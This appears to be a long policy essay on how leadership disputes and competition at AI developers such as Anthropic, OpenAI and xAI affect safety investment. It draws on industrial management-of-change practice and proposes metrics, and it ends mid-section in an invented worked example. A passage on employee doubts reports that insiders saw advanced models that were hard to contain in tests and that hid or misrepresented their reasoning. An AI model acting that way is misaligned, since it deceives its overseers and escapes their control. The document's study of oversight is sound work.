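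The delay is nevertheless strong evidence against the idea that competition always forces safety investment down. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, so it faced pressure from new investors as well as competitors. The company may also have acted out of self-interest. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that called for new legislation, and a company that wants rules for everyone benefits from looking willing to follow them. A good reputation also helps with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. Even if the motive was selfish, the delay still meant six more weeks of security work.

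How Anthropic made the decision matters more for leadership conflict. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if the company failed to meet a published standard, whoever was in charge. In November the company chose to pause under a chief executive who favoured it, and a successor with other priorities could choose differently. Replacing a rule with discretion has probably made safety at Anthropic more dependent on its leaders, so a dispute that removed them could do more damage now than in 2023. The old rule gave only partial protection, however, because the company was able to rewrite it.

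### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's new risk reports let outsiders examine its safety work directly. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR, which had also examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

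They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This reassurance is worrying because, if low risk depends on limited abilities, it will disappear as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. Safety would then erode even if staffing and monitoring stayed the same.

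The review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A single assessment also cannot show whether monitoring improved or worsened after the policy change in February.

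METR had much more access for two further publications in November, on the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said that this kind of disagreement made its old policy hard to apply. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so anyone tracking the company over time has to check whether its models or its definitions have changed.

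Although METR had more access, Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions are a second way in which competition weakens safety work, because they keep outsiders from checking the evidence even when the developer cooperates. METR was able to disclose that there were redactions and describe most of what they covered.

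### Employees' doubts

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

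Employees with direct knowledge of the consequences feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several said their executives did not understand how severe the risks had become. OpenAI cited its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The company also said that it might hold back even at a cost and that it had already delayed pretraining.

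Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report but a small share of the thousands of staff at the two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. Mills does not say how many sources worked at each company. That breakdown would help explain why they were worried. OpenAI had reorganised its safety teams and dismissed three safety researchers in the months before, so if staff at Anthropic were equally worried, the cause would more likely be something the companies share, such as models improving faster than the methods for controlling them.

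Doubts like these could themselves lead to a leadership conflict, in which case the weak safeguards would have come before it.

### Separating conflict from competition

People who run AI developers say that competition discourages caution. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. Their view deserves weight because they take part in the decisions, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down.

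Anthropic's policy change fits that view. If the company's account of its reasons is accurate, a developer can weaken an important safety commitment without a fight over who leads it. An official announcement would probably not mention such a fight, so internal records would be better evidence. Even if they confirmed the company's account, the case would show only that commitments can weaken without conflict. Conflict could still make matters worse at a company that has both problems, as OpenAI may have had after November 2023.

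Measuring that extra effect would require developers that are similar except in leadership conflict, but these three differ in almost every respect. Musk controls xAI and reportedly dislikes safety restrictions, whereas Amodei says he helped found Anthropic to make the whole industry safer. Their companies could invest differently in safety because the two men want different things, whether or not either company had a leadership dispute.

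The companies also react to each other, which can hide an effect of conflict. Suppose two developers each test new models for eight weeks. A leadership dispute at one cuts its testing to five weeks, so it releases models sooner. The other, afraid of falling behind, cuts its own testing to seven weeks. Comparing the two would suggest that the dispute reduced testing by two weeks, when it actually reduced testing by three weeks at the first company and one week at the second. Some of what looks like an effect of competition at Anthropic could therefore have begun with a leadership conflict at another company.

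## Assessing the safety effects of a reorganisation before it happens

It is hard to tell what reorganisation did to safety work at OpenAI or xAI, partly because neither company has published a record of who did which safety tasks before its reorganisation. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear sites make such records for management of change, a formal review of how a planned change could affect safety. No AI rule clearly requires a developer to do the same before it merges its safety and research teams, although the European Union's code of practice comes close to requiring it.

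### From equipment to people

Management of change is easiest to understand when the change is to equipment. An engineer who wants to fit a different type of valve has to show that it can withstand the pressure and that the operators know how to use it. A reorganisation can remove a safeguard just as a change of equipment can. If the technician who tests an alarm moves to another department and nobody takes over the testing, the alarm may stop working without anyone noticing.

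Companies have tended to review reorganisations less thoroughly than new equipment. HSE's 2003 guidance, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, gives two reasons: the effects of reorganisation were less well understood, and there were no robust, generally accepted methods for assessing them. Its example is a 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical plant in Castleford, England, which killed five employees while workers were cleaning potentially unstable sludge out of a vessel. After a recent reorganisation, the cleaning had been organised by inexperienced team leaders under an overworked manager.

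### The procedure

HSE advises companies to put a senior and highly influential manager in charge of the safety side of a reorganisation. This gives safety a sponsor while other managers are arguing over budgets and job titles. The review then has five main steps:

1. **Record who performs each safety task now.** The list should include occasional duties, such as a role in emergencies, and the time and skills that each task needs. Staff should help to write it, because some of what they do is not in any job description.
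2. **Map each task to the new structure.** Every task needs a named person who will do it after the change.
3. **Look for gaps and overloads.** A task may have no owner, or one person may have inherited two tasks that have to happen at the same time.
4. **Set conditions for going ahead.** For example, a manager may not cut staff until their replacements have finished training.
5. **Check again afterwards.** HSE suggests planning reviews for up to a year after the change, because some effects are subtle or delayed.

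Mapping can miss problems that appear only under pressure, so HSE also recommends testing the new structure against realistic emergencies. Four people may be enough to run a plant on an ordinary night but too few to shut it down while fighting a fire.

The transition needs its own assessment, because even a reorganisation that will eventually reduce the workload usually increases it at first. People have to train their successors and rewrite procedures while still doing their normal jobs. HSE recommends making changes in stages and being ready to reverse them if they prove dangerous. It also recommends independent reviewers, since managers who are enthusiastic about a plan, or under pressure to save money, are poor judges of its risks.

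### Nuclear sites

HSE's guidance is not compulsory, but the law is stricter for the most hazardous sites. Operators of the largest chemical sites must revise the safety report they submit to regulators if a reorganisation could significantly affect the control of major accidents. Nuclear operators need a licence, and its condition 36 covers organisational capability. *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) updated in April 2026, reproduces the condition.

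Under the condition, an operator must have enough money and staff to run the site safely. It must also classify each organisational change by its importance to safety and document why the change is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a reorganisation, and the operator may not resume it without ONR's consent.

The assessment starts from a "nuclear baseline", a description of the posts, skills and staff numbers that the site needs. Operators have to justify this baseline rather than assume that their existing structure is adequate. Otherwise, a company already short of safety staff could pass a review as long as the reorganisation did not make the shortage worse.

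ONR also warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which a company makes a major change through a series of small ones that each look harmless. The Ministry of Defence's piecemeal assessment of its cost cuts before the Nimrod fire had a similar weakness.

The condition covers changes to the board and senior executives that could significantly affect nuclear safety, so a change of leaders can require a review even if every safety team stays in place. A similar review of OpenAI's 2023 board changes would have covered whether the new directors knew as much about AI safety as those who had left.

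### The unfinished American recommendation

BP did not assess how cuts and reorganisations at its Texas City refinery would affect safety. In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration amend its process safety rule to require such assessments. The assessments would cover mergers, reorganisations, changes in staffing or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts, when these might affect process safety.

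OSHA replied that its rule already covered changes of this kind. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009) explained the agency's position to its regional administrators. A company must review an organisational change if it leads to a change in a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. Cutting the number of operators would usually require a review, because those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures. Replacing corporate staff whose duties don't involve operations or maintenance would not require one.

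On this reading, BP should have reviewed its decision to merge two control-room jobs at Texas City. The rule less clearly covered the closure of Amoco's central process safety group in Chicago, since BP could have argued that a corporate office did not operate or maintain any plant.

The CSB classed OSHA's response as unacceptable. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) explains that OSHA can withdraw a memorandum more easily than a rule, and that a company fined on the basis of a memorandum could argue that the rule itself had not given fair warning. The CSB also cited a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies included organisational change in their reviews.

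By March 2025 the other 25 recommendations from the Texas City investigation were closed, but the CSB still listed this one as open in March 2026. A new rule is unlikely soon. OSHA's July 2026 regulatory agenda lists an update of the process safety rule only as a long-term action, and the law firm Orr & Reno (2026) notes that the agency does not expect to act on such items within 12 months. Even if OSHA does update the rule, it might not include the CSB's proposal.

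### Do reviews prevent accidents?

The CSB and HSE base their case for these reviews on accidents and regulators' experience rather than a comparison of accident rates. The CSB's conclusion that reviews would have made the Texas City explosion less likely is an informed judgement.

Even a lower accident rate among the 44% of companies in the 2002 survey would not show that reviews reduce accidents, because careful companies may both review their reorganisations and maintain their equipment. It would be more convincing if accidents fell at sites that had to start doing reviews but not at other sites.

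Reviews are probably best at catching simple omissions, such as a test that no team has taken over. They are less likely to help when managers already know about a risk and accept it, as BP's managers did when they went without a second control-room operator at Texas City.

The main objection to management of change is that it turns into paperwork. BP's incomplete handover forms at Macondo are one example. Even a document approved by an independent adviser can be worthless, as the Nimrod's safety case was.

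Regulators try to prevent this by checking more than the paperwork. ONR tells inspectors to confirm that the person in a post can realistically do the job, not just that the post is filled. Inspectors interview people from the board to the shop floor, examine selected changes, and check whether the company did what its review recommended. In the United States, Fairfax told inspectors to consider citing companies that had reviewed a change but been slow to act on the result.

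AI developers have no equivalent inspectors, so outsiders would need another way to tell whether a review is more than a formality. The most useful sign may be whether reviews ever delay, alter or reverse a reorganisation. If a company approves 50 reorganisations in a row without changing any of them, its reviewers probably have no power to object.

Reviews take time and AI developers reorganise often, so a full review of every new reporting line would be wasteful and would encourage people to fill in forms without thinking. The nuclear industry matches the depth of a review to the possible harm, which is a sensible approach for AI developers too. Changing who can stop a release needs a full review, while moving two researchers to another desk needs only a few minutes' thought.

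### Reviewing a merger of safety and research

Suppose an AI developer plans to put its safety teams under an executive who also manages research, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The reviewer should not work for that executive, and ideally would report to the board. After listing the existing safety tasks, the reviewer could ask:

| Safety task | What the merger could change | Question for the company |
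|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | The people who decide may now report to the executive who wants the launch | Who outside research can refuse a release? |
| Testing models | Testers may also have to help with training experiments | How much testing time will each model get, and who can reduce it? |
| Obtaining computing power | Safety teams may lose their separate budget | When chips are short, who decides whose experiments stop? |
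| Responding to incidents | Contact lists may name people who have moved | Who can shut down a misbehaving AI agent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? |
| Working with outside evaluators | The staff responsible may have a new manager | What can they share without asking permission? |
| Raising concerns | An employee's concern may be about the head of the merged department | Whom can the employee tell instead? |

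The next step is to estimate workload. For example, ten testers might have 400 working hours a week between them. Testing takes 280 hours and incidents take 60, which leaves 60 spare. After the merger, the research teams want 100 hours of their help with training experiments, which brings the total to 440. In the week before a launch, testing rises to 360 hours and the total to 520, which is 30% more than the testers can do. Before the merger, the same week would have needed 420 hours, which they could have covered with a little overtime.

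A scenario test would show how managers handle a safety problem just before a launch under the new structure. The reviewer might ask them to act out a case in which a model fails an alignment test two days before its release, while the head of the merged department is travelling. If they disagree about who can postpone the release, the company has found the gap in authority before a real launch. Three days before the Macondo blowout, John Guide was still asking what authority he had.

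The review should also consider what the merger could improve, such as testers' access to models during training. The reviewer could therefore approve the merger if the company first names someone outside research who can refuse a release, and if it reserves enough of the testers' time for launch weeks. The follow-up review should take place soon after the first major release under the new structure.

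A boardroom dispute may leave no time for such an assessment. OpenAI's directors could hardly have asked staff to map safety tasks before dismissing Altman without revealing their plan, and people who resign in protest don't wait for a review. An up-to-date register of tasks would still have helped, because it could have shown at once how far the Superalignment team relied on Sutskever to get computing power. HSE recommends keeping such a register so that companies don't have to start from nothing with each change.

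### What AI rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a safety review before a reorganisation. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign this chapter agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the organisation, and to give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture, for instance by not retaliating against employees who raise concerns.

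The code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it meets several conditions. One is that the executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also in charge of research or product development. A company that merged research and safety under a single head would not meet this condition unless it gave the monitoring role to someone else. It could also try to show that it had allocated responsibility properly in another way, so the merger would not automatically break the code.

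Companies that sign the code must describe the allocation of responsibility in their safety frameworks and send updates to the EU's AI Office. The office should therefore learn of a merger that changes this allocation, but the public might not. The company would have to reassess its framework before the merger only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the change would seriously undermine the framework. The company makes that judgement first, so an executive who is confident about a merger could conclude that no assessment is needed.

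California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not require developers to assess a reorganisation in advance. It does require the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Whether they must disclose a merger depends on how much detail they had published about the old structure. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because they don't have to correct the framework when the head of safety leaves if it never named that person.

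The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its six signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each has also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

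None of these commitments requires a company to assess or disclose a merger of its safety and research teams. The commitments do not specify whom the internal team should report to, so a team inside the research department could apparently qualify. The auditors could still ask for a record of who can stop a release and how that has changed, but Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

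## Measures that could show safety investment falling

A few figures tracked over time, such as the computing power that safety teams receive each quarter and the share of failed tests that delay a release, could show whether a leadership dispute has reduced safety investment. AI developers probably have most of these figures already but publish very few. Companies that run refineries and oil rigs have measured safety for decades, and their mistakes show which measures are unreliable.

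### Lessons from refineries and oil rigs

Other companies besides BP have judged the risk of a disaster by counting injuries. In 2010, Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award for its low injury rate. A few weeks later, a heat exchanger almost 40 years old burst there and killed seven workers, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

A quota can make a sensible measure unreliable. Transocean, which owned the *Deepwater Horizon*, required everyone on the rig to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Crew members said the quota produced pointless observations that obscured real concerns, and that safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content. Some hesitated to write cards because they had seen managers punish or even fire colleagues over them. An AI developer that set a target for the number of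 concerns staff raise could expect similar results.

Companies can also tie safety bonuses to the wrong measures. Transocean based a fifth of its executives' bonuses on safety, but the formula counted injuries and dropped objects and left out the risk of a blowout. For 2010, when 11 people died on its Deepwater Horizon rig, the formula produced a safety payout of 115%. The directors cut this to 67.4%, and after a public outcry the executives' safety bonuses went to the victims' families.

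An AI developer that reports no skipped safety reviews should also have to explain how it knows. About eight months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained that the company's leading indicators were "just different incident metrics". He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a discussion of the risks. He expected them to answer "zero", which would let him ask how they knew.

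BP's 2009 scorecard for the Gulf of Mexico had rows for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks, but no figures in either. BP did record exceptions to its drilling standards. Its policy allowed them only in exceptional circumstances, but the company processed six while planning Macondo and seven more after drilling began. Frequent exceptions can mean that managers have become lax or that the rules no longer fit the work. In several requests, BP said the standards did not suit deepwater wells, so someone has to read the requests as well as count them to tell which explanation applies.

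Measures also differ in how quickly they show a change. The Norwegian oil company Statoil distinguished slow measures, such as audits every two or three years, from ones that show whether a safeguard is working now. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and lost the resulting dispute within four days. An annual audit would have been useless during that time, though it might have revealed the effects later.

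Speakers at a 2012 U.S. Chemical Safety Board hearing warned companies not to collect too many indicators or expect any one set to prevent every disaster. They also said that collecting data breeds cynicism if senior managers don't act on it.

### Resources and authority

In the tables below, "auditor" means an outside reviewer with access to internal records.

| What to count | Baseline | Who can see it | How quickly it moves | How it could mislead |
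|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power delivered to safety teams, as a share of the company's total and of any promise | The previous four quarters | Board, auditor | Within a quarter | The company relabels product testing as safety research |
| People in safety posts | The number before the dispute, and the number of models they test | Board, auditor | Months | Managers give safety staff other work |
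| Share of safety staff who leave | Research and product staff of the same rank | Board, auditor; the public for senior staff | Weeks to months | Transfers to other teams don't count as departures |
| Managers between the head of safety and the chief executive | The organisation chart before the dispute | Board, auditor; sometimes the public | At once | A high rank may carry little influence |
| Rank and department of the person who chairs release decisions | The previous year's meetings | Board, auditor | At the next release | Executives may settle the matter before the meeting |
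| Share of failed tests that delay or change a release | Earlier releases | Board, auditor; occasionally the public | One or two releases | Testers avoid tests that a model might fail |

Computing power is probably the most informative of these measures, because experiments are hard to run without it and a company can withdraw it without firing anyone. OpenAI reviewed its computing allocations every quarter, so its directors could have compared the Superalignment team's share before and after Altman's dismissal. The comparison would be valid only if "safety research" meant the same thing in both periods.

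Companies rarely disclose how many people work on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sent nine AI developers a survey that asked how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five companies returned it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving their size. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

The number of people on a safety team is a better measure than the percentage of posts filled. A team with 50 posts and 40 people is 80% staffed, but it becomes fully staffed if the company abolishes the ten vacancies.

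Influence is harder to record than formal authority, which can be tracked through facts such as the falling rank of the officers who chaired the Nimrod committee. The best evidence of authority is how a developer responds when a model fails a safety test. Suppose two developers each delay two releases in a year because of failed tests. If three models failed at the first developer and 12 at the second, the first acted on two-thirds of its failures and the second on a sixth. A count of delays alone would make them look equally careful.

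A board should also count how often executives overrule safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on serious risks. They also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. The power to overrule does little harm if executives never use it, and only internal records can show whether they do.

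### Time and commitments

| What to count | Baseline | Who can see it | How quickly it moves | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of safety testing before release | Earlier models with a similar level of risk | Auditor, outside evaluators | At the next release | AI agents can run more tests in fewer days |
| Share of planned tests run on the version released | A test plan written before the results are known | Auditor; the public if the company reports it | At the next release | The company describes later changes as minor |
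| Commitments met on time | The dates first published | The public | Months | The company moves the date or promises something vague |
| Rules removed or weakened in each new version of the safety framework | The previous version, and competitors' revisions | The public | Months to a year | One large change can matter more than ten small ones |
| Exceptions to the company's own safety rules | Exceptions per release before the dispute | Board, auditor | At the next release | Weak rules need few exceptions |

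Testing time can fall from 30 days to 20 just because automated tests keep getting faster. The drop is more worrying if the company has cut tests that can't be rushed, such as human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that no company had run such a trial on the models they assessed. A list of tests the company planned but didn't run would therefore be a useful supplement to the number of days.

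Tests on an earlier version can give false reassurance. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they had released their latest flagship models unchanged after the final safety tests. Google DeepMind reported "very minor" later changes, which the public summary of its tests had not mentioned. It still chose the survey answer for companies that had documented all such changes, and pointed to a fuller report on an earlier model. The changes may well have been harmless, but the answer shows why an auditor should compare the tested and released versions directly rather than rely on a questionnaire.

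Published commitments are the easiest measure for outsiders to follow. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models become too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The four companies have different leadership histories, so competition is a more likely common cause than leadership conflict. An analyst who looked only at OpenAI could easily have blamed the change on its 2023 leadership dispute.

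A company may loosen a rule for good reason, such as dropping a test that no longer measures anything useful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell sensible revisions from a declining commitment to safety unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Publishing a log would take almost no effort, so a company that refuses to do so deserves some suspicion.

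### Outside checks and willingness to speak up

| What to count | Baseline | Who can see it | How quickly it moves | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' access: days, model version, internal records and freedom to publish | The last agreement with the same evaluator | Evaluators; partly the public | At the next release | A company may admit more evaluators but show each of them less |
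| Serious safety fixes past their original due date | The number overdue before the dispute | Board, auditor | Weeks | Managers extend deadlines or close fixes without testing them |
| Share of staff concerns that receive a decision on time | Earlier quarters | Board, auditor | Within a quarter | Frightened staff raise fewer and easier concerns |
| Share of staff who say they can raise concerns without fear | Earlier answers to the same question, and answers from other departments | Board, auditor; the public if the company agrees | Weeks, with a short survey | The most worried staff may have left |
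| People who lose their jobs within a year of raising a concern | Similar staff who raised none | Board, auditor; sometimes the public | Weeks to months | The company may have had another good reason |

Outside evaluators' access can improve in one respect while worsening in another. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers versions of its model without the usual safety training or filters, which lets them see what the model can do at its worst. But it said that outside testing finished only after many of its staff had begun using the model, which is too late for dangers that arise during internal use, however much access the testers have.

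The number of overdue safety fixes changes quickly and is easy to understand, but it includes only problems that somebody has found. BP's 2009 scorecard recorded no overdue actions from its safety audits in the Gulf of Mexico and no changes to their deadlines, yet the Macondo blowout happened there in April 2010.

An audit can also misjudge what it examines. A 2009 audit requested by BP judged the *Deepwater Horizon*'s written plans for risky jobs generally acceptable. After the blowout, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the plan for the final pressure test gave the crew no criteria for recognising an unsafe well. The Board recommended comparing routine audits with the findings from accidents and near misses. An AI developer could likewise check what share of the weaknesses discovered by users and outside evaluators it had already found in its own tests. If that share falls after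 a reorganisation, the internal tests have probably got worse.

The Future of Life Institute's standard for willingness to speak up is that at least 70% of a company's staff agree in an anonymous survey that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and that the company has had no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The survey is a good idea, but departures can distort the result. If 60 of 100 employees agree and 20 of those who disagree then leave, 60 of the remaining 80 agree. The score rises from 60% to 75%, above the 70% threshold, although nobody has become more willing to speak up. Interviews with people who leave would help correct this.

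The number of concerns staff raise is a poor measure, because a fall may only mean that they are more afraid to speak up. Better measures are how the company responded to each concern and what later happened to the person who raised it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 would count under the last measure only if they had raised concerns beforehand, and even then three people are too few to establish a pattern.

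### What existing assessments measure

Outside assessors have mostly had to work with what companies publish. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI compared 12 companies' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity explains only part of the shortfall.

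The gap was widest for risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture. The median score was 20%, compared with 75% for the best practices combined. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Risk executives and internal auditors are the people most likely to object when a new leadership team cuts safety work. However, SaferAI's evaluation covered companies' written commitments rather than their practice, so a company could halve its safety staff and keep its score if it didn't change those commitments.

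The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader, with 37 indicators that include test results, incidents and whistleblowing. Seven experts graded the evidence. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, and xAI fell from a D to an F.

These changes are weak evidence that either company's safety investment fell. The institute had added indicators for military use and for the handling of major incidents, one reviewer was new, and reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, so its lower grade may partly reflect the missing response. The evidence ends on 3 June, before OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Some indicators concern policy rather than practice, such as whether a company has endorsed a call for a temporary ban on superintelligence.

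In the section on whistleblowing, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each averaged more than five out of ten for the quality of their policies. But all nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their systems were effective, for instance by tracking how long investigations take or how often people suffer retaliation. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a zero can mean that a company keeps no such figures or that it keeps them secret. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture.

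Independent auditors could fill many of these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them confidential access to records of computing allocations and governance, to training processes, and to staff for interviews, which would let them check most of the measures in the tables. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, which would involve more internal information and a review of the whole organisation. The top level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

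They also recommend timing checks according to how fast the thing being checked can change. Auditors would review governance and safety culture periodically, and again after events such as a new release or a serious incident. The dismissal of a chief executive or the departure of a head of safety should also trigger a review, since either can suddenly make earlier conclusions about governance outdated.

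Several of the proposal's authors have a conflict of interest, because they work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from it. Miles Brundage also led the AGI Readiness team that OpenAI dissolved when he left. These connections are a reason to take the proposal's safeguards seriously, though they don't make the proposal wrong. The safeguards include disclosure of auditors' financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

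### Paper commitments and actual practice

A company's score for its published safety framework is a poor measure of its safety investment, because the framework is weak evidence of what the company does. SaferAI's researchers list this among the limitations of their own evaluation, and the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows how inaccurate a safety document can be.

A company's safety framework is useful as a baseline. If the company promises in it that a named committee will approve each release, an auditor can check the minutes. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was badly worded, but it included a figure that journalists and senators could ask about. Nobody can check a promise that a company "may consider" pausing, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found language of that kind in most of the documents.

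Penalties for breaking commitments could lead companies to promise less. Under California's SB 53, for example, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. Outsiders should therefore consider how many commitments a company makes and how precise they are, as well as the share it keeps. A company that keeps both of its two vague promises has not necessarily done better than one that keeps eight of ten precise ones.

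### Why culture should not be a single score

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety comes from the way people, technology and incentives interact, so good results for each part don't show that the whole is safe. They also warn that companies can treat risk management as an end in itself and that some standards are easy to game. On this view, a culture score might just give executives another target to hit.

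A single average score can hide the one weakness that matters, such as a well-funded safety team not being allowed to delay a release. But some of the conditions that Kroll and colleagues recommend can be observed, including senior posts for safety staff, tolerance of habitual critics, and honest reviews after near misses. A board could ask what happened to the careers of the last three people who delayed a launch, which would reveal more about the culture than the average of 20 survey questions.

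Numbers are most useful for deciding where to start asking questions. If departures from one safety team double after a dispute, interviewers can find out whether its members lost computing power, disliked a new manager or received better offers. At Texas City, the Telos consultants' interviews gave a much more accurate picture of the refinery's problems than its injury rate did.

### The measures most worth collecting

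Most companies would ignore a monthly report with 16 measures in it. These five would cover most of the ways in which a leadership dispute could reduce safety investment:

1. The computing power each safety team asked for and received every quarter.
2. Every serious safety test that a model failed, and whether the company then fixed the problem, delayed the release, granted an exception or overruled the testers.
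3. The days of testing on the version released, with a list of planned tests that nobody ran.
4. Serious safety fixes past their original due date.
5. Departures and dismissals from safety teams, compared with research and product teams of similar rank.

All five measures come from records that a well-run developer would need anyway, and they are harder to manipulate together than separately. A company could inflate its figure for computing power by relabelling product tests as safety work, but that would not shorten the list of unfixed problems. If testers avoided tests that a model might fail, more planned tests would be recorded as not run.

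Staff surveys are not quite useful enough to include in the list because few people answer candidly when they fear for their jobs, and that fear is greatest during a leadership dispute. Surveys are more useful if an outside organisation runs them and the company has asked the same question for years.

Outsiders who can't see internal records should track revisions to safety frameworks, senior departures and the terms evaluators get. These would have revealed Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, but not the shortage of chips on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Outsiders learned of the shortage because Jan Leike complained publicly when he resigned and insiders talked to a journalist.

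Whoever collects the figures has to start before a dispute, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline once the people who kept the records have left. An auditor should also hold a copy of the definitions used in the figures. If new leaders want to change what counts as safety research, the company could report the figures under both the old and new definitions for a year.

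## A worked example: reading the measures during a governance crisis

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with a safety team of 25, which normally loses 15% of its members a year. In early January, its board dismisses the chief executive, then reinstates them a week later. By the end of June, four members of the safety team have left. The board has reason to look further, but the four departures are weak evidence on their own, because a team this small loses four people in six months fairly often.

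### Four departures from a team of 25

At 15% a year, the team should lose 3.75 people a year, or about 1.9 in six months. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when departures are independent and happen at a steady rate. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* departures is *m*ᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Adding up the chances gives:

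| Departures in six months | Chance at the normal rate | Chance if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | 12% | 52% |
| Five or more | 4% | 32% |
| Six or more | 1% | 18% |

Even if nothing had changed, Larkfield would lose four or more people in about one half-year out of eight. If the board waited for a fifth departure before reacting, false alarms would fall to 4%. But it would then miss a real doubling of the departure rate about two-thirds of the time, and no threshold avoids both problems in a team of 25.

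### Why colleagues leave together

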